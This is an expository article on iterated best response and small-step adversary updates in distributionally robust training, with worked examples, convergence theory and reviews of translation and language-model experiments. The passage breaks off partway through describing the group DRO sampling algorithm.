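# Iterated best response in minimax and distributionally robust training

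## The training game and its two players

Iterated best response is a procedure for solving two-player games. The players take turns, each making its best move against the other's last one. In machine learning, the game is used to train a model to perform well under unfavourable conditions. One player is the model, which adjusts its parameters θ to lower its loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are. The other is an adversary, a few lines of the training program that set how much each group of the training data counts so as to raise the loss. The adversary is meant to stop the model from achieving a good average while failing on a small part of the data.

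This is a minimax problem because the model minimises the quantity that the adversary maximises. When the adversary adjusts the weights on the data, the problem is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In related research, the adversary instead perturbs individual inputs, for example by changing the pixels of an image.

### Where average loss falls short

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. If group i makes up a fraction p_i of the data, and L_i(θ) is the model's average loss on that group, this average is Σ p_i L_i(θ). A group with one percent of the data has a weight of only 0.01, so a model of limited capacity can do very badly on it while barely raising the average loss.

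In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured how adding newswire to the training data affects a language model's ability to predict Yelp reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A model trained on 10% reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43. All the mixtures contained the same number of review sentences, so the added news caused the increase.

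Classifiers show a similar gap. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained standard networks on three datasets: bird photographs, celebrity faces, and sentence pairs where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from the other. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on the birds, 94.8% on the faces and 82.5% on the sentence pairs, but accuracy on the worst group in each dataset was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The smallest group in the bird data, waterbirds against a land background, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

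The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst groups, so they had failed to generalise. Their training loss was close to zero everywhere, and reweighting it could not have changed much. Weights begin to matter when the model cannot fit every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters, training on the average loss gave 35.7% training accuracy in the worst bird group, while training on the worst group's loss gave 97.5%.

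### The game and its saddle point

Replace the fixed proportions p_i by weights q_i that the adversary controls. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the payoff of the game is the weighted loss

F(θ, q) = Σ q_i L_i(θ).

The adversary has to pick q from an uncertainty set U, a collection of weightings fixed in advance. The highest value it can reach against a given model is the robust loss,

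φ(θ) = max over q in U of F(θ, q),

and the goal of robust training is the θ with the lowest φ. A pair (θ*, q*) is a saddle point if neither player gains by moving alone:

F(θ*, q) ≤ F(θ*, q*) ≤ F(θ, q*) for every θ and every q in U.

A model with the lowest robust loss is part of a saddle point only under certain conditions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that robust training is a sequential game: the model player chooses θ first, and the adversary then chooses q knowing θ. The order makes no difference when F is convex in θ and concave in q, by Sion's minimax theorem (1958). F is linear in q, so the condition on q always holds for a convex U. The condition on θ holds if every L_i is convex, which is true for linear regression but not for neural networks.

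Sagawa and colleagues prove that, in the convex case, the robust parameter also minimises the weighted loss for some weighting in the uncertainty set. They show that this can fail without convexity, using a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but for any fixed weights, the minimiser of the weighted loss lies elsewhere and has a worst-case loss of 1.0. The robust solution is therefore not a best response to any weighting, so a method that retrains the model to the optimum for given weights can never reach it.

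### Three uncertainty sets

The largest choice of U is the full simplex, which contains every weighting. A linear function on the simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, so the adversary can maximize the weighted loss by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. This gives φ(θ) = max L_i(θ), the group DRO objective of Sagawa and colleagues.

Zhou, Levy and colleagues object to group DRO with a small example in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021). One model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three groups, and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO selects the second model because its worst loss is 1.0 rather than 1.1, though almost anyone would choose the first.

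A milder set comes from conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. It caps each weight at q_i ≤ p_i/α for some α between 0 and 1, so the robust loss is the average over the worst fraction α of the data. At α = 1 the set contains only the original proportions, and when α is no larger than the smallest p_i it is the full simplex. To find the best response, the adversary starts with the highest-loss group and fills each group to its cap until the weights sum to one. With α = 0.2, losses of 40, 30 and 60, and proportions of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the third group receives its cap of 0.5, the first receives the remaining 0.5, and the second gets nothing. (Oren and colleagues give this example with 0.8 for the second group, which makes the proportions add up to 1.1; the answer is the same.) On the three-group example of Zhou and colleagues, with equal proportions and α = 2/3, the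 CVaR losses are 0.6 and 1.0, so this set ranks the two models sensibly. The robust loss still leaves out the losses outside the worst fraction.

The chi-square ball limits the total departure from a reference distribution p, usually the proportions in the data:

Σ p_i(q_i/p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Papers scale ρ differently, which matters when comparing published settings. Zhou and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum, so their ρ is half of the ρ in the formula above. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) does the same.

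As long as no weight would have to turn negative, the robust loss on this ball has a closed form. Write u_i = q_i/p_i − 1 for the relative change in each weight. The weighted loss is then the mean loss plus the covariance of u with the losses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

φ(θ) = mean of the L_i + √(ρ × variance of the L_i),

with both moments taken under p. Every group therefore counts, and the adversary raises a group's weight in proportion to how far its loss lies above the mean. In general the best response has the form q_i ∝ p_i max(0, L_i − η), with a threshold η that a one-dimensional search finds quickly. Zhou and colleagues set their ρ to 0.1 in the three-group example, which is 0.2 here. The formula gives 0.43 + √(0.2 × 0.222) = 0.64 for the uneven model, as they report, and 1.0 for the uniform one.

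### A two-group example

One small game is enough to follow most of the later arguments by hand. It has a single parameter and two groups, with losses

L_1(θ) = (θ − 1)² and L_2(θ) = (θ + 1)² + 1.

The loss of group 1 has its minimum of 0 at θ = 1, and the loss of group 2 has its minimum of 1 at θ = −1. For any weights, setting the derivative of F to zero gives the model's best response θ = q_1 − q_2. If group 1 makes up 90% of the data, ordinary training therefore ends at θ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 on the large group and 4.24 on the small one.

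If the adversary can choose from the full simplex, φ is the larger of the two losses. The difference L_1 − L_2 = −4θ − 1 is zero at θ = −0.25. L_1 is larger and decreases with θ below that point, and L_2 is larger and increases above it, so φ has its minimum at θ* = −0.25, where both losses equal 1.25² = 1.5625.

θ* is the model's best response only if q_1 − q_2 = −0.25. Since the weights sum to one, q* = (0.375, 0.625). The adversary cannot gain by deviating from q*, because the two losses are equal at θ* and every weighting yields 1.5625, so (θ*, q*) is a saddle point. The max-min calculation gives the same result. If the model plays its best response to every q, the payoff is 5q_2 − 4q_2², which peaks at q_2 = 0.625 with the value 1.5625.

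At the saddle point the adversary is indifferent between all its moves. Only one of them, q*, keeps the model where it is.

With a chi-square ball around equal proportions, the constraint reduces to (q_1 − q_2)² ≤ ρ. When ρ ≥ 0.0625, the ball contains q* and the saddle point is the same as on the simplex. For smaller ρ, the adversary chooses a point on the edge of the ball, the saddle point moves to θ = −√ρ, and group 2 still has the higher loss.

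The constant 1 in L_2 represents difficulty that no training can remove. In text, some topics are inherently harder to predict, so Oren and colleagues subtract an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss before the adversary compares them. Subtracting the 1 here makes the game symmetric and moves its saddle point to θ = 0 with equal weights. Which group is worst off therefore depends on the baseline used to measure the losses.

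### Danskin's theorem

To lower φ by gradient descent one needs its gradient, and φ contains a maximum that changes with θ. Danskin's theorem says that this causes no trouble where the adversary's best response is unique: the gradient of the robust loss is the gradient of the weighted loss, with the weights held fixed at that best response. In symbols, if q(θ) is the only maximiser, then

∇φ(θ) = Σ q_i(θ) ∇L_i(θ).

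With the weights fixed at the best response to θ, the weighted loss F is a function of the parameters alone. The function φ is never below F, because it takes the maximum over all weights, and the two are equal at θ. The gap between them is therefore smallest at θ, so if φ has a gradient there, it must equal the gradient of F. For smooth losses and a closed, bounded U, the gradient exists if the best response is unique.

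A tie is a point where the adversary has more than one best response. On the simplex, this happens whenever two or more groups share the highest loss. On a chi-square ball too small to touch the edges of the simplex, it happens only when all the group losses are equal. At a tie, φ can have a kink and no gradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem in a form that covers ties when the losses are convex. The subgradients of φ, the slopes that stand in for a gradient at a kink, are then all the mixtures of the gradients at the tied best responses. In the two-group example, the gradients at θ = −0.25 are −2.5 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 2, so every number from −2.5 to 1.5 is a subgradient. Zero is one of them, since 0.375 × (−2.5) + 0.625 × 1.5 = 0, so the point is a minimum. The weights in that mixture, 0.375 and 0.625, are the saddle-point weights.

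Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) extend the result to non-convex losses in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*. If F is strongly concave in q, meaning it curves downward by at least a fixed amount, the best response is unique everywhere and φ is smooth. If F is only concave in q, any best response still gives a subgradient of φ. The weighted loss is linear in q, so in general only the second case applies to it.

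A step against a subgradient can raise the robust loss when the adversary has more than one optimal choice. In the example, a step against either group's gradient from θ = −0.25 raises φ, since φ is already at its minimum there. This contradicts a corollary that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) draws for adversaries that perturb inputs, which is that a step against the gradient at the adversary's optimum lowers the robust loss as long as that gradient is not zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) relays the same objection from Latorre and colleagues, that a step that helps against one worst case may hurt against others. The theorem also requires a true maximiser, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, and an inferior solution to the inner problem can yield a direction of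 zero and stall the descent. This second difficulty is mild for group weights, because the adversary's problem is easy to solve to high accuracy once the group losses are known.

### Three ways to play

Published methods differ in how far each player moves before the other replies. In the table, the arrow means "replace by", and η and γ are step sizes.

| Scheme | Model's move | Adversary's move |
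|---|---|---|
| Exact iterated best response | θ ← the minimiser of F(·, q) | q ← the maximiser of F(θ, ·) in U |
| Max-oracle descent | θ ← θ − η Σ q_i ∇L_i(θ) | q ← the maximiser of F(θ, ·) in U |
| Primal-dual method | θ ← θ − η Σ q_i ∇L_i(θ) | q ← a small step from the old q towards higher F, kept inside U |

In the primal-dual method, the gradient of F with respect to q_i is L_i(θ), so the adversary's step raises the weights of groups with high losses. On the simplex, the adversary usually multiplies each q_i by exp(γL_i(θ)) and rescales the weights to sum to one. On the chi-square ball, it adds γL_i(θ) to each weight and projects the result onto the ball.

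Exact iterated best response and max-oracle descent have the same entry in the adversary's column, which causes much confusion because authors speak of "best response" in both cases. The algorithms differ in the model's column. Max-oracle descent is gradient descent on φ, by Danskin's theorem, and uses the weights only to compute the gradient. Exact iterated best response moves the model straight to the optimum for the last weights, however far away that is, and does not follow a gradient of φ.

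Max-oracle descent also goes by several names. Jin and colleagues call it "gradient descent with max-oracle", *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) calls it "GDmax", and Levy and colleagues call it the "full-batch subgradient method". Zhou and colleagues write down exact iterated best response as their scheme, but they run one epoch of training (a single pass over data resampled according to q) between changes of the weights, which falls between the first two rows of the table. Oren and colleagues let the adversary respond optimally to a running average of past losses while the model takes single gradient steps, and Zhou and colleagues call this a hybrid.

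Training methods rarely compute the model's full best response because it requires an entire training run, while the adversary's requires only a sort or a one-dimensional search over a handful of groups.

### Four meanings of "converges"

Papers use "convergence" for four different claims, and a method can satisfy one but fail another. The most natural reading is that the last iterate, the pair (θ, q) after the final round, settles at a saddle point as the number of rounds grows. Practitioners who keep the final model tend to assume something like this.

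Many classical theorems are instead about the average iterate, the mean of all of a player's values so far. Weights that alternate forever between (1, 0) and (0, 1) never converge, but their mean tends to (0.5, 0.5). For their primal-dual algorithm, Sagawa and colleagues bound the robust loss at the average of the parameters, assuming convex losses. Such results are usually derived from each player's regret, which measures how much worse it did over all rounds than its best fixed move would have done. For a neural network, the average of many parameter vectors may be a poor model even when each of them is a good one.

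A third claim is that the value φ(θ) approaches its minimum. Since φ(θ) is already the maximum over q, this implies nothing about the weights. In the two-group example, the robust loss at θ = −0.24 is 1.5776, within one percent of the optimum, whatever weighting the adversary chose last.

For non-convex losses even that is too much to ask in general, and the theorems promise near-stationarity, a point where φ is almost flat. Kinks complicate the definition. The slope of φ is 1.52 at θ = −0.24 and −2.52 at θ = −0.26, so a test for small slopes rejects every point except the exact minimum. Both Jin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues therefore measure the slope of a smoothed function, the Moreau envelope

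φ_λ(θ) = min over w of φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ).

With λ = 0.25, the envelope's slope at θ = −0.24 is 0.04 because θ is close to the minimum. A small slope means that θ is near a point where φ has a small subgradient.

The near-stationarity claim also applies to some iterate, not necessarily the last, and the algorithms in both papers return an iterate at random. The claim covers only θ, and Lin and colleagues say their proof allows "significant changes" in the adversary's variable even when the parameters are very close to stationary.

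## The case for best responses: reweight, retrain, repeat

The adversary's optimal weights take little computation, so supporters of best responses see no reason to approach them gradually. They would set the weights to their optimum, train the model on them, and then repeat. They consider training the model the harder part, because changes in the adversary's weights can destabilize it.

### Best responses to average losses

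Oren and colleagues used this kind of adversary to train language models on text without group labels. They sorted the sentences into ten topics with a topic model, which clusters sentences by the words they contain. The adversary chose topic weights from the CVaR set. When they removed the topics and let the adversary weight individual sentences, it could put its weight on garbled ones, and perplexity on reviews went above 80 at α = 0.2 for every mixture of reviews and news.

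Computing the adversary's best response to the current model requires every topic's loss at the current parameters, which takes a pass over the whole training set. Oren and colleagues avoid this by having the adversary respond to the average of the losses already computed for each topic during training. The rule is loosely based on "Be the Leader", a strategy for repeated games that always picks the move with the best total result so far. The adversary's move is therefore optimal against the model's past losses but only approximately optimal against its current parameters.

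The model's response is one gradient step. The program still samples training sentences in their original proportions, so it multiplies each gradient by q_i/p_i to give the topics their new weights. That ratio is 1/α for a topic at its cap and zero for a topic with no weight. With α = 0.2, the model learns from roughly a fifth of the sentences and takes steps five times as large on them. Because the method was unstable at small α, the final version kept α at 0.2 or above, kept the ratio at 0.1 or above, and weighted recent losses more heavily in the average.

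On the mixture with 10% reviews, this training lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another site, which were absent from the training data. With the cautious setting α = 0.2 and training data made up entirely of reviews, perplexity was only about 2 points worse than with ordinary training. All of these figures compare robust with ordinary training, so they are stronger evidence for the objective than for any particular adversary rule.

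### Resampling instead of weighted gradients

Zhou and colleagues keep the adversary's best response but object to weighting the gradients. They direct this criticism at primal-dual methods, but it applies equally to the model's step in Oren and colleagues' algorithm. If Turkish makes up 3.9% of the data and the adversary raises its weight to 19%, every Turkish gradient grows almost fivefold. Weighting therefore changes the effective learning rate from one batch to the next. Transformers, the networks behind most translation and language models, are very sensitive to the learning rate schedule, and Zhou and colleagues report that these networks trained poorly with weighted gradients.

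The alternative is to sample training examples in proportion to q and leave the gradients unchanged. A primal-dual method changes its weights at every step, so it would have to change the sampling each time too. Zhou and colleagues consider that impractical because deep learning software works better when batches are planned for a whole epoch, especially when training runs on several machines. They want weights that stay fixed for an epoch, which computing a full best response between epochs allows.

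The second half of this argument is convenience. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) describes a sampler that draws each group according to the adversary's current weights, and its robust training experiments use it. This sampling removes the weight q_i from the model's gradient but puts it in the denominator of the adversary's estimate of each group's loss, so a group that is rarely sampled produces a very large estimate when it is drawn.

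Theory supports the first half. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, study a loss with two valleys, one for each group. The deeper valley belongs to a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the sample. With a learning rate of 0.5, weighted gradients soon moved the parameter from the deeper valley to the shallower one, while resampling kept it in place. Their stability conditions for the deeper valley allow learning rates up to 2 with resampling but only up to 1/3 with weighted gradients. These limits differ by a factor of 6, the same factor (0.6/0.1) by which the weighted method multiplies the small group's gradients.

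In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on Transformers that translate from English. They prove that weighting and resampling are equivalent when each step uses all the data, but that weighted gradients have higher variance when steps use random samples. In a model for Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient's size was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. The resampled model learned faster, but with enough training both methods reached the same validation loss. Heavy resampling also led to overfitting on Romanian, which had 600,000 training sentences against 40 million for French. Because the weights stayed fixed during each run, the experiment isolates the effect that Zhou and colleagues complain about and shows that it mainly affects training speed.

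### One round of the algorithm

Zhou and colleagues train a single model to translate between English and several other languages, with each language pair as a group. They first train an ordinary model and record its loss b_i on every pair. The robust run starts with q equal to the proportions in the data and then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw sentence pairs from each language pair in proportion to q_i and shuffle them.
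2. Train the model on this sample for one epoch with ordinary, unweighted gradient steps.
3. During the epoch, update a running loss for each language pair: 0.1 times the new loss plus 0.9 times the old running loss.
4. At the end of the epoch, subtract the baseline from the running loss to get v_i.
5. Find the q in the chi-square ball that maximises Σ q_i v_i.

The running loss is an exponential moving average, and the factor 0.1 is its parameter λ. It takes almost no extra computation, because training computes the losses anyway. The last 22 readings make up 90% of the average. The published pseudocode takes a reading for every sentence pair, so the adversary's estimate for a whole language would depend mostly on about two dozen pairs. One reading per batch would be much steadier, since a batch in these experiments holds 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

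The resulting weights depended on more than the amount of data. In a set of eight languages from TED talks, the adversary raised the weights of the small languages early in training. Hindi, with 18,798 sentences, soon reached a low loss and lost its extra weight. Korean had the most sentences, 205,640, but its loss stayed high and the adversary gave it extra weight throughout. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main advantage over fixed sampling rules, which use only the size of each corpus.

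### Solving for the weights

To derive the threshold form of the adversary's best response in step 5, start from the payoff Σ q_i v_i. Attach a multiplier κ to the condition that the weights sum to one and a multiplier μ/2 to the limit on Σ p_i(q_i/p_i − 1)². For every group with a positive weight, the derivative with respect to q_i must be zero:

v_i − κ − μ(q_i/p_i − 1) = 0.

Solving for the weight gives q_i = (p_i/μ)(v_i − η), where η = κ − μ. The formula would make the weight negative for any group with v_i below η, so such a group gets zero. Writing (x)_+ for the larger of x and 0, the best response is

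q_i ∝ p_i (v_i − η)_+.

Since the weights must sum to one, η is the only unknown left. Inserting the weights into the constraint shows how far a given η takes them from p:

D(η) = Σ p_i (v_i − η)_+² / (Σ p_i (v_i − η)_+)² − 1.

For a very low η, the terms v_i − η are all nearly equal and D is close to zero. D grows as η rises, because low-loss groups then lose more of their weight in relative terms. The payoff is linear in q, so the adversary chooses a q on the boundary of the ball, where D(η) = ρ, unless the ball contains the worst group's corner of the simplex, in which case all the weight goes to that group. Bisection finds η by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half in which D crosses ρ. For N groups and accuracy ε, this takes on the order of N log(1/ε) operations.

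The three-language example of Zhou and colleagues illustrates the search. The uneven model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, the proportions are equal, and their ρ = 0.1 corresponds to a target of D = 0.2. D is too small at η = −1, where it is 0.108, and too large at η = 0, where it is 1.18. The midpoint −0.5 gives 0.255, then −0.75 gives 0.159 and −0.625 gives 0.198, and the search converges to about −0.621. The weights are then 0.228, 0.228 and 0.544, and the robust loss is 0.228 × 0.1 + 0.228 × 0.1 + 0.544 × 1.1 = 0.64, which agrees with the closed form.

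On the full simplex, the best response to the uneven model would be (0, 0, 1), so the next epoch would contain only the third language. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues rule out iterated best response for group DRO and train that objective only with a primal-dual method. Their ball prevents such extremes. In their experiments on data from WMT, an annual translation competition, German made up 49.9% of the sentences. They set ρ to 0.3, which keeps German between 11% and 89% of every epoch and Turkish at or below 19%. The case for full best responses therefore depends on an uncertainty set in which even the most extreme weighting gives a usable training mixture.

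### Baseline losses

News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so without a correction the model of Oren and colleagues concentrated almost entirely on news. To estimate each topic's unavoidable loss, they fitted a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. The bigram model's poor predictions hardly matter if they are about equally poor on all topics. The weights sum to one, so adding the same constant to every v_i leaves the best response unchanged.

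Zhou and colleagues subtract the loss of an ordinary translation model, which they treat as the minimum performance they want on each language. The result depends on how that model's training data was sampled. Temperature sampling makes each language's share proportional to its number of sentences raised to the power 1/τ, so τ = 1 keeps the original proportions and τ = 100 makes the shares almost equal.

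On one TED set, the robust model's average BLEU score (overlap with a human translation; higher is better) for translation out of English was 22.21 with the τ = 1 baseline and 21.37 with the τ = 100 baseline. Ordinary training scored 21.46, so using the τ = 100 baseline erased the whole gain. Some of these languages had only a few thousand sentences, and the τ = 100 baseline model, which saw them as often as the large ones, memorized them. Its loss on them was so low that the robust model always seemed to lag behind, and the adversary gave them too much weight. On the WMT data, where the smallest corpus had 195,762 sentences, the robust model did better with the τ = 100 baseline, scoring 20.62 against 20.34 with τ = 1.

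A suitable baseline also made the results less sensitive to the radius of the ball, ρ. Doubling ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 on the TED set lowered the score by 0.33 without a baseline and by 0.08 with the τ = 1 baseline. The baseline requires a complete ordinary training run beforehand, which Zhou and colleagues leave out when they describe their method's overhead as negligible.

### The translation experiments of 2021

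The main comparison between algorithms used WMT data for German, French, Tamil and Turkish. The table gives average BLEU scores over the four languages.

| Training method | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball, best response and resampling | 25.06 | 20.72 |
| Chi-square ball, primal-dual | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| CVaR, best response and resampling | 24.52 | 19.82 |
| CVaR, algorithm of Oren and colleagues | 23.97 | 19.82 |
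| Full simplex, primal-dual | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 5 | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Original proportions, τ = 1 | 23.99 | 19.87 |

Iterated best response with the chi-square ball came first in both directions and was the only robust method that beat temperature sampling with a well-chosen τ. It also had the highest average on the TED data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that iterated best response clearly outperforms primal-dual training on both uncertainty sets.

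The evidence is weaker than that, because the paper reports no repeated runs and we can't tell how much of a half-point gap is chance. For CVaR, the two algorithms tied overall on translation out of English, but the best-response version was about half a point better on Tamil and Turkish and about half a point worse on German and French.

The comparison also changes several things at once. According to the paper, existing robust methods weight the gradients, while the new algorithm resamples the data and updates the adversary once per epoch instead of once per step. The two CVaR rows help to separate these effects, because the adversary gives a full best response in both. For translation into English, resampling once per epoch added 0.55 points under CVaR, slightly more than the 0.49-point gap between the two chi-square rows, so the chi-square gain could come entirely from how the algorithm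 applies the weights. For translation out of English, the chi-square gap was 0.73 points and the CVaR gap was zero, so resampling alone does not explain the whole gain.

A difference in learning rates also weakens the comparison with temperature sampling. Both methods started from the same maximum rate, but the temperature-sampling runs lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of steps, while the best-response runs halved it every 100,000 steps. The best-response rate was five times the other just before the first halving and still about twice as high at the end of training. Zhou and colleagues chose the halving schedule because their training data keeps changing, but they do not report how temperature sampling performs with it.

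In translation out of English, temperature sampling stayed ahead only on Turkish, with 16.09 against 15.53. With τ = 5, Turkish makes up about 18% of the training data and Tamil about 22%. This mixture is just outside the chi-square ball, so the adversary could never have chosen it during training.

### How far the algorithm is from exact best responses

One epoch of training is far too short for the model to reach a best response, and each epoch starts from the parameters where the last one ended. At around 30 tokens per sentence, an epoch of the WMT data takes a little over 2,000 steps, so the adversary changes the weighting about 130 times in a run of 300,000 steps. The model never settles at the optimum for any one weighting, and its parameters reflect many recent weightings. This is probably an advantage for neural networks. In the counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues, no fixed weighting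 leads to the robust solution, but this rules out success only for a model that trains to the optimum each time.

The adversary's move is also approximate. Its formula is exact, but it uses losses measured earlier in the epoch, when the parameters were different. A group with a low weight supplies few new loss measurements, and one with zero weight supplies none, so its running loss stays fixed and the adversary can't respond if the model gets worse on that group. Oren and colleagues avoid this problem because they sample sentences in the original proportions whatever the weights are.

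Zhou and colleagues cite a game theory textbook for the claim that iterated best response converges to the equilibrium under mild assumptions, but that claim is about exact best responses by both players.

### Later uses

Jiao, Tu and colleagues (2022) soon tested the method at large scale. *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages* reimplements it for a system that translates between 24 African languages, English and French, keeping the chi-square ball, with ρ = 0.1, and the baselines from an ordinary model. After 100,000 steps, the average BLEU score over 100 translation directions was 16.71, compared with 15.03 for a model trained with temperature sampling. The finished system, which also used synthetic data and separate models for language families, placed first in the competition.

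The gain was much larger than in the earlier experiments, but it did not go mainly to the weakest directions. After 200,000 steps, translation had improved by 2.50 points into English, 2.11 into French, and 0.97 between African languages. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the method favours the dominant languages when a model translates in many directions at once, and they call for a version that helps the others more. A robust objective is supposed to help the weakest groups most. The groups here overlap because many share English or French as the target language, so extra training on one of them also helps the others with the same target.

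Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to large language models in *DRPruning*. They cut a model with 7 billion parameters down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion, then trained it further on text from seven domains, such as web pages, books and computer code. At regular intervals they measured the loss on held-out text from every domain, and the adversary responded to these measurements. This avoids stale readings, because all the losses are measured with the same parameters and even a domain with little weight gets a fresh measurement. They also fitted a curve to the losses so far to predict each domain's final loss, and used this prediction in place of the baseline model.

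Best responses alone did not help here. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, plain distributionally robust training scored 0.26 points lower on average over 15 tasks than training with fixed proportions, while the full method of Deng and colleagues scored 0.95 points higher. Besides predicting the baselines, the full method slowly moves the centre of the chi-square ball towards the adversary's recent choices, within fixed limits. It raised the share of Wikipedia text from the fixed 4.5% to 18.4%, whereas plain robust training lowered it to 3.8%. Deng and colleagues attribute the plain version's poor result to its sensitivity to the baselines and the centre of the ball, which also mattered a great deal in the TED experiments.

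Outside language processing, *Distributionally Robust Control with Constraints on Linear Unidimensional Projections* (2025) uses alternating best responses to choose a control input that works under the worst plausible disturbances. The adversary places a fixed number of equally likely points where they do the most damage. The paper warns that best-response dynamics do not converge in every game. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) works on the full simplex, which Zhou and colleagues had excluded, and uses a softened response that spreads weight over the groups with nearly the highest loss.

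## The case for small steps by the adversary

Best-response methods need additions such as running averages of the losses, floors under the weights or a small uncertainty set to keep the adversary from overreacting. Supporters of small steps instead limit the size of each update. The adversary shifts its current weights slightly towards the groups with high losses and relies on later rounds to correct its mistakes. Supporters cite a classical theorem about averages in repeated games and the fact that training batches give only noisy estimates of the group losses.

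### Regret and the averaging inequality

Suppose the players make the moves θ_t and q_t in rounds t = 1 to T. Their regrets are

R_θ = Σ F(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ F(θ, q_t),

R_q = max over q in U of Σ F(θ_t, q) − Σ F(θ_t, q_t),

where the sums run over the rounds. A player learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per round tends to zero.

An adversary that reacts strongly to the last round can do much worse than one that never changes its weights. Suppose the losses of two groups alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the adversary always puts all its weight on the group with the higher loss in the previous round. It scores 0 in every round after the first, while any fixed weighting scores a total of about T/2 over T rounds.

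When we add the two regrets, the payoffs from actual play cancel:

R_θ + R_q = max over q of Σ F(θ_t, q) − min over θ of Σ F(θ, q_t).

Let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of the moves. If the losses are convex, F(θ̄, q) is at most the mean of the F(θ_t, q) for every q. Since F is linear in q, F(θ, q̄) equals the mean of the F(θ, q_t) for every θ. Dividing by T therefore gives

max over q of F(θ̄, q) − min over θ of F(θ, q̄) ≤ (R_θ + R_q)/T.

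The left side is the duality gap, the total amount the players could gain if each deviated alone from the averaged pair. It is zero at a saddle point and positive elsewhere. Its first term is the robust loss φ(θ̄), and its second term is at most the lowest possible robust loss, so φ(θ̄) exceeds that minimum by at most the gap.

Freund and Schapire used regret in this way to solve games with finitely many moves in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). One player learns gradually, and the other plays a best response to each new move. The inequality allows this because an adversary that maximises F(θ_t, ·) in every round has a regret of zero or less. The inequality also covers max-oracle descent for this reason, provided the adversary knows the exact losses at the current parameters. The argument for small steps therefore depends on the noise as well as on regret, since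 regret alone gives the adversary no reason to avoid best responses.

### The exponentiated-gradient update

An adversary that wants a higher payoff without moving far from its current weights can maximise

γ Σ q_i L_i(θ_t) − KL(q‖q_t), where KL(q‖q_t) = Σ q_i log(q_i/q_{t,i}).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights is from another. With a multiplier κ for the condition that the weights sum to one, the derivative with respect to q_i is zero when

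γL_i(θ_t) − log(q_i/q_{t,i}) − 1 − κ = 0.

The solution is the multiplicative rule

q_{t+1,i} ∝ q_{t,i} exp(γL_i(θ_t)).

This rule is called exponentiated gradient, multiplicative weights or Hedge, the name Freund and Schapire gave it in 1997. In the two-group example at θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.04 and 4.24, a best response on the simplex moves the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1), while the multiplicative rule with γ = 0.1 moves them only to (0.855, 0.145).

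To bound the regret, suppose all losses lie between 0 and M and the n weights start equal. Let W_t be the sum over groups of exp(γ × the group's total loss up to round t), so that W_0 = n. The definition of the weights gives

W_t/W_{t−1} = Σ q_{t,i} exp(γL_i(θ_t)) ≤ exp(γF(θ_t, q_t) + γ²M²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the mean of an exponential. Multiplying over all rounds shows that log W_T is at most log n + γ Σ F(θ_t, q_t) + γ²M²T/8. It is also at least γ times the total loss of the worst group, because W_T contains that group's term. Together these bounds give

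R_q ≤ (log n)/γ + γM²T/8.

Increasing γ reduces the first term and increases the second. The bound is smallest at γ = √(8 log n/T)/M, which gives R_q ≤ M√(T log n/2). With four groups, losses of at most 1 and 10,000 rounds, γ is 0.033 and the regret per round is at most 0.0083. With 64 groups, the regret per round is at most 0.0144, because the bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

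The model can use ordinary gradient descent. If its parameters stay in a convex region of diameter D and its gradients have length at most G, a suitable step size keeps its regret below DG√T. The duality gap of the averages is then at most

(DG + M√(log n/2))/√T.

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Regret under the adversary's rule can actually grow as √T. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a construction by Chen and Peng (2020) in which multiplicative weights has regret of this order even though each player has only two moves.

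### Group DRO with sampled examples

Sagawa and colleagues turned this scheme into a training algorithm for the full simplex. Sagawa and colleagues repeat three operations:

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw one training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × the loss on that example), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
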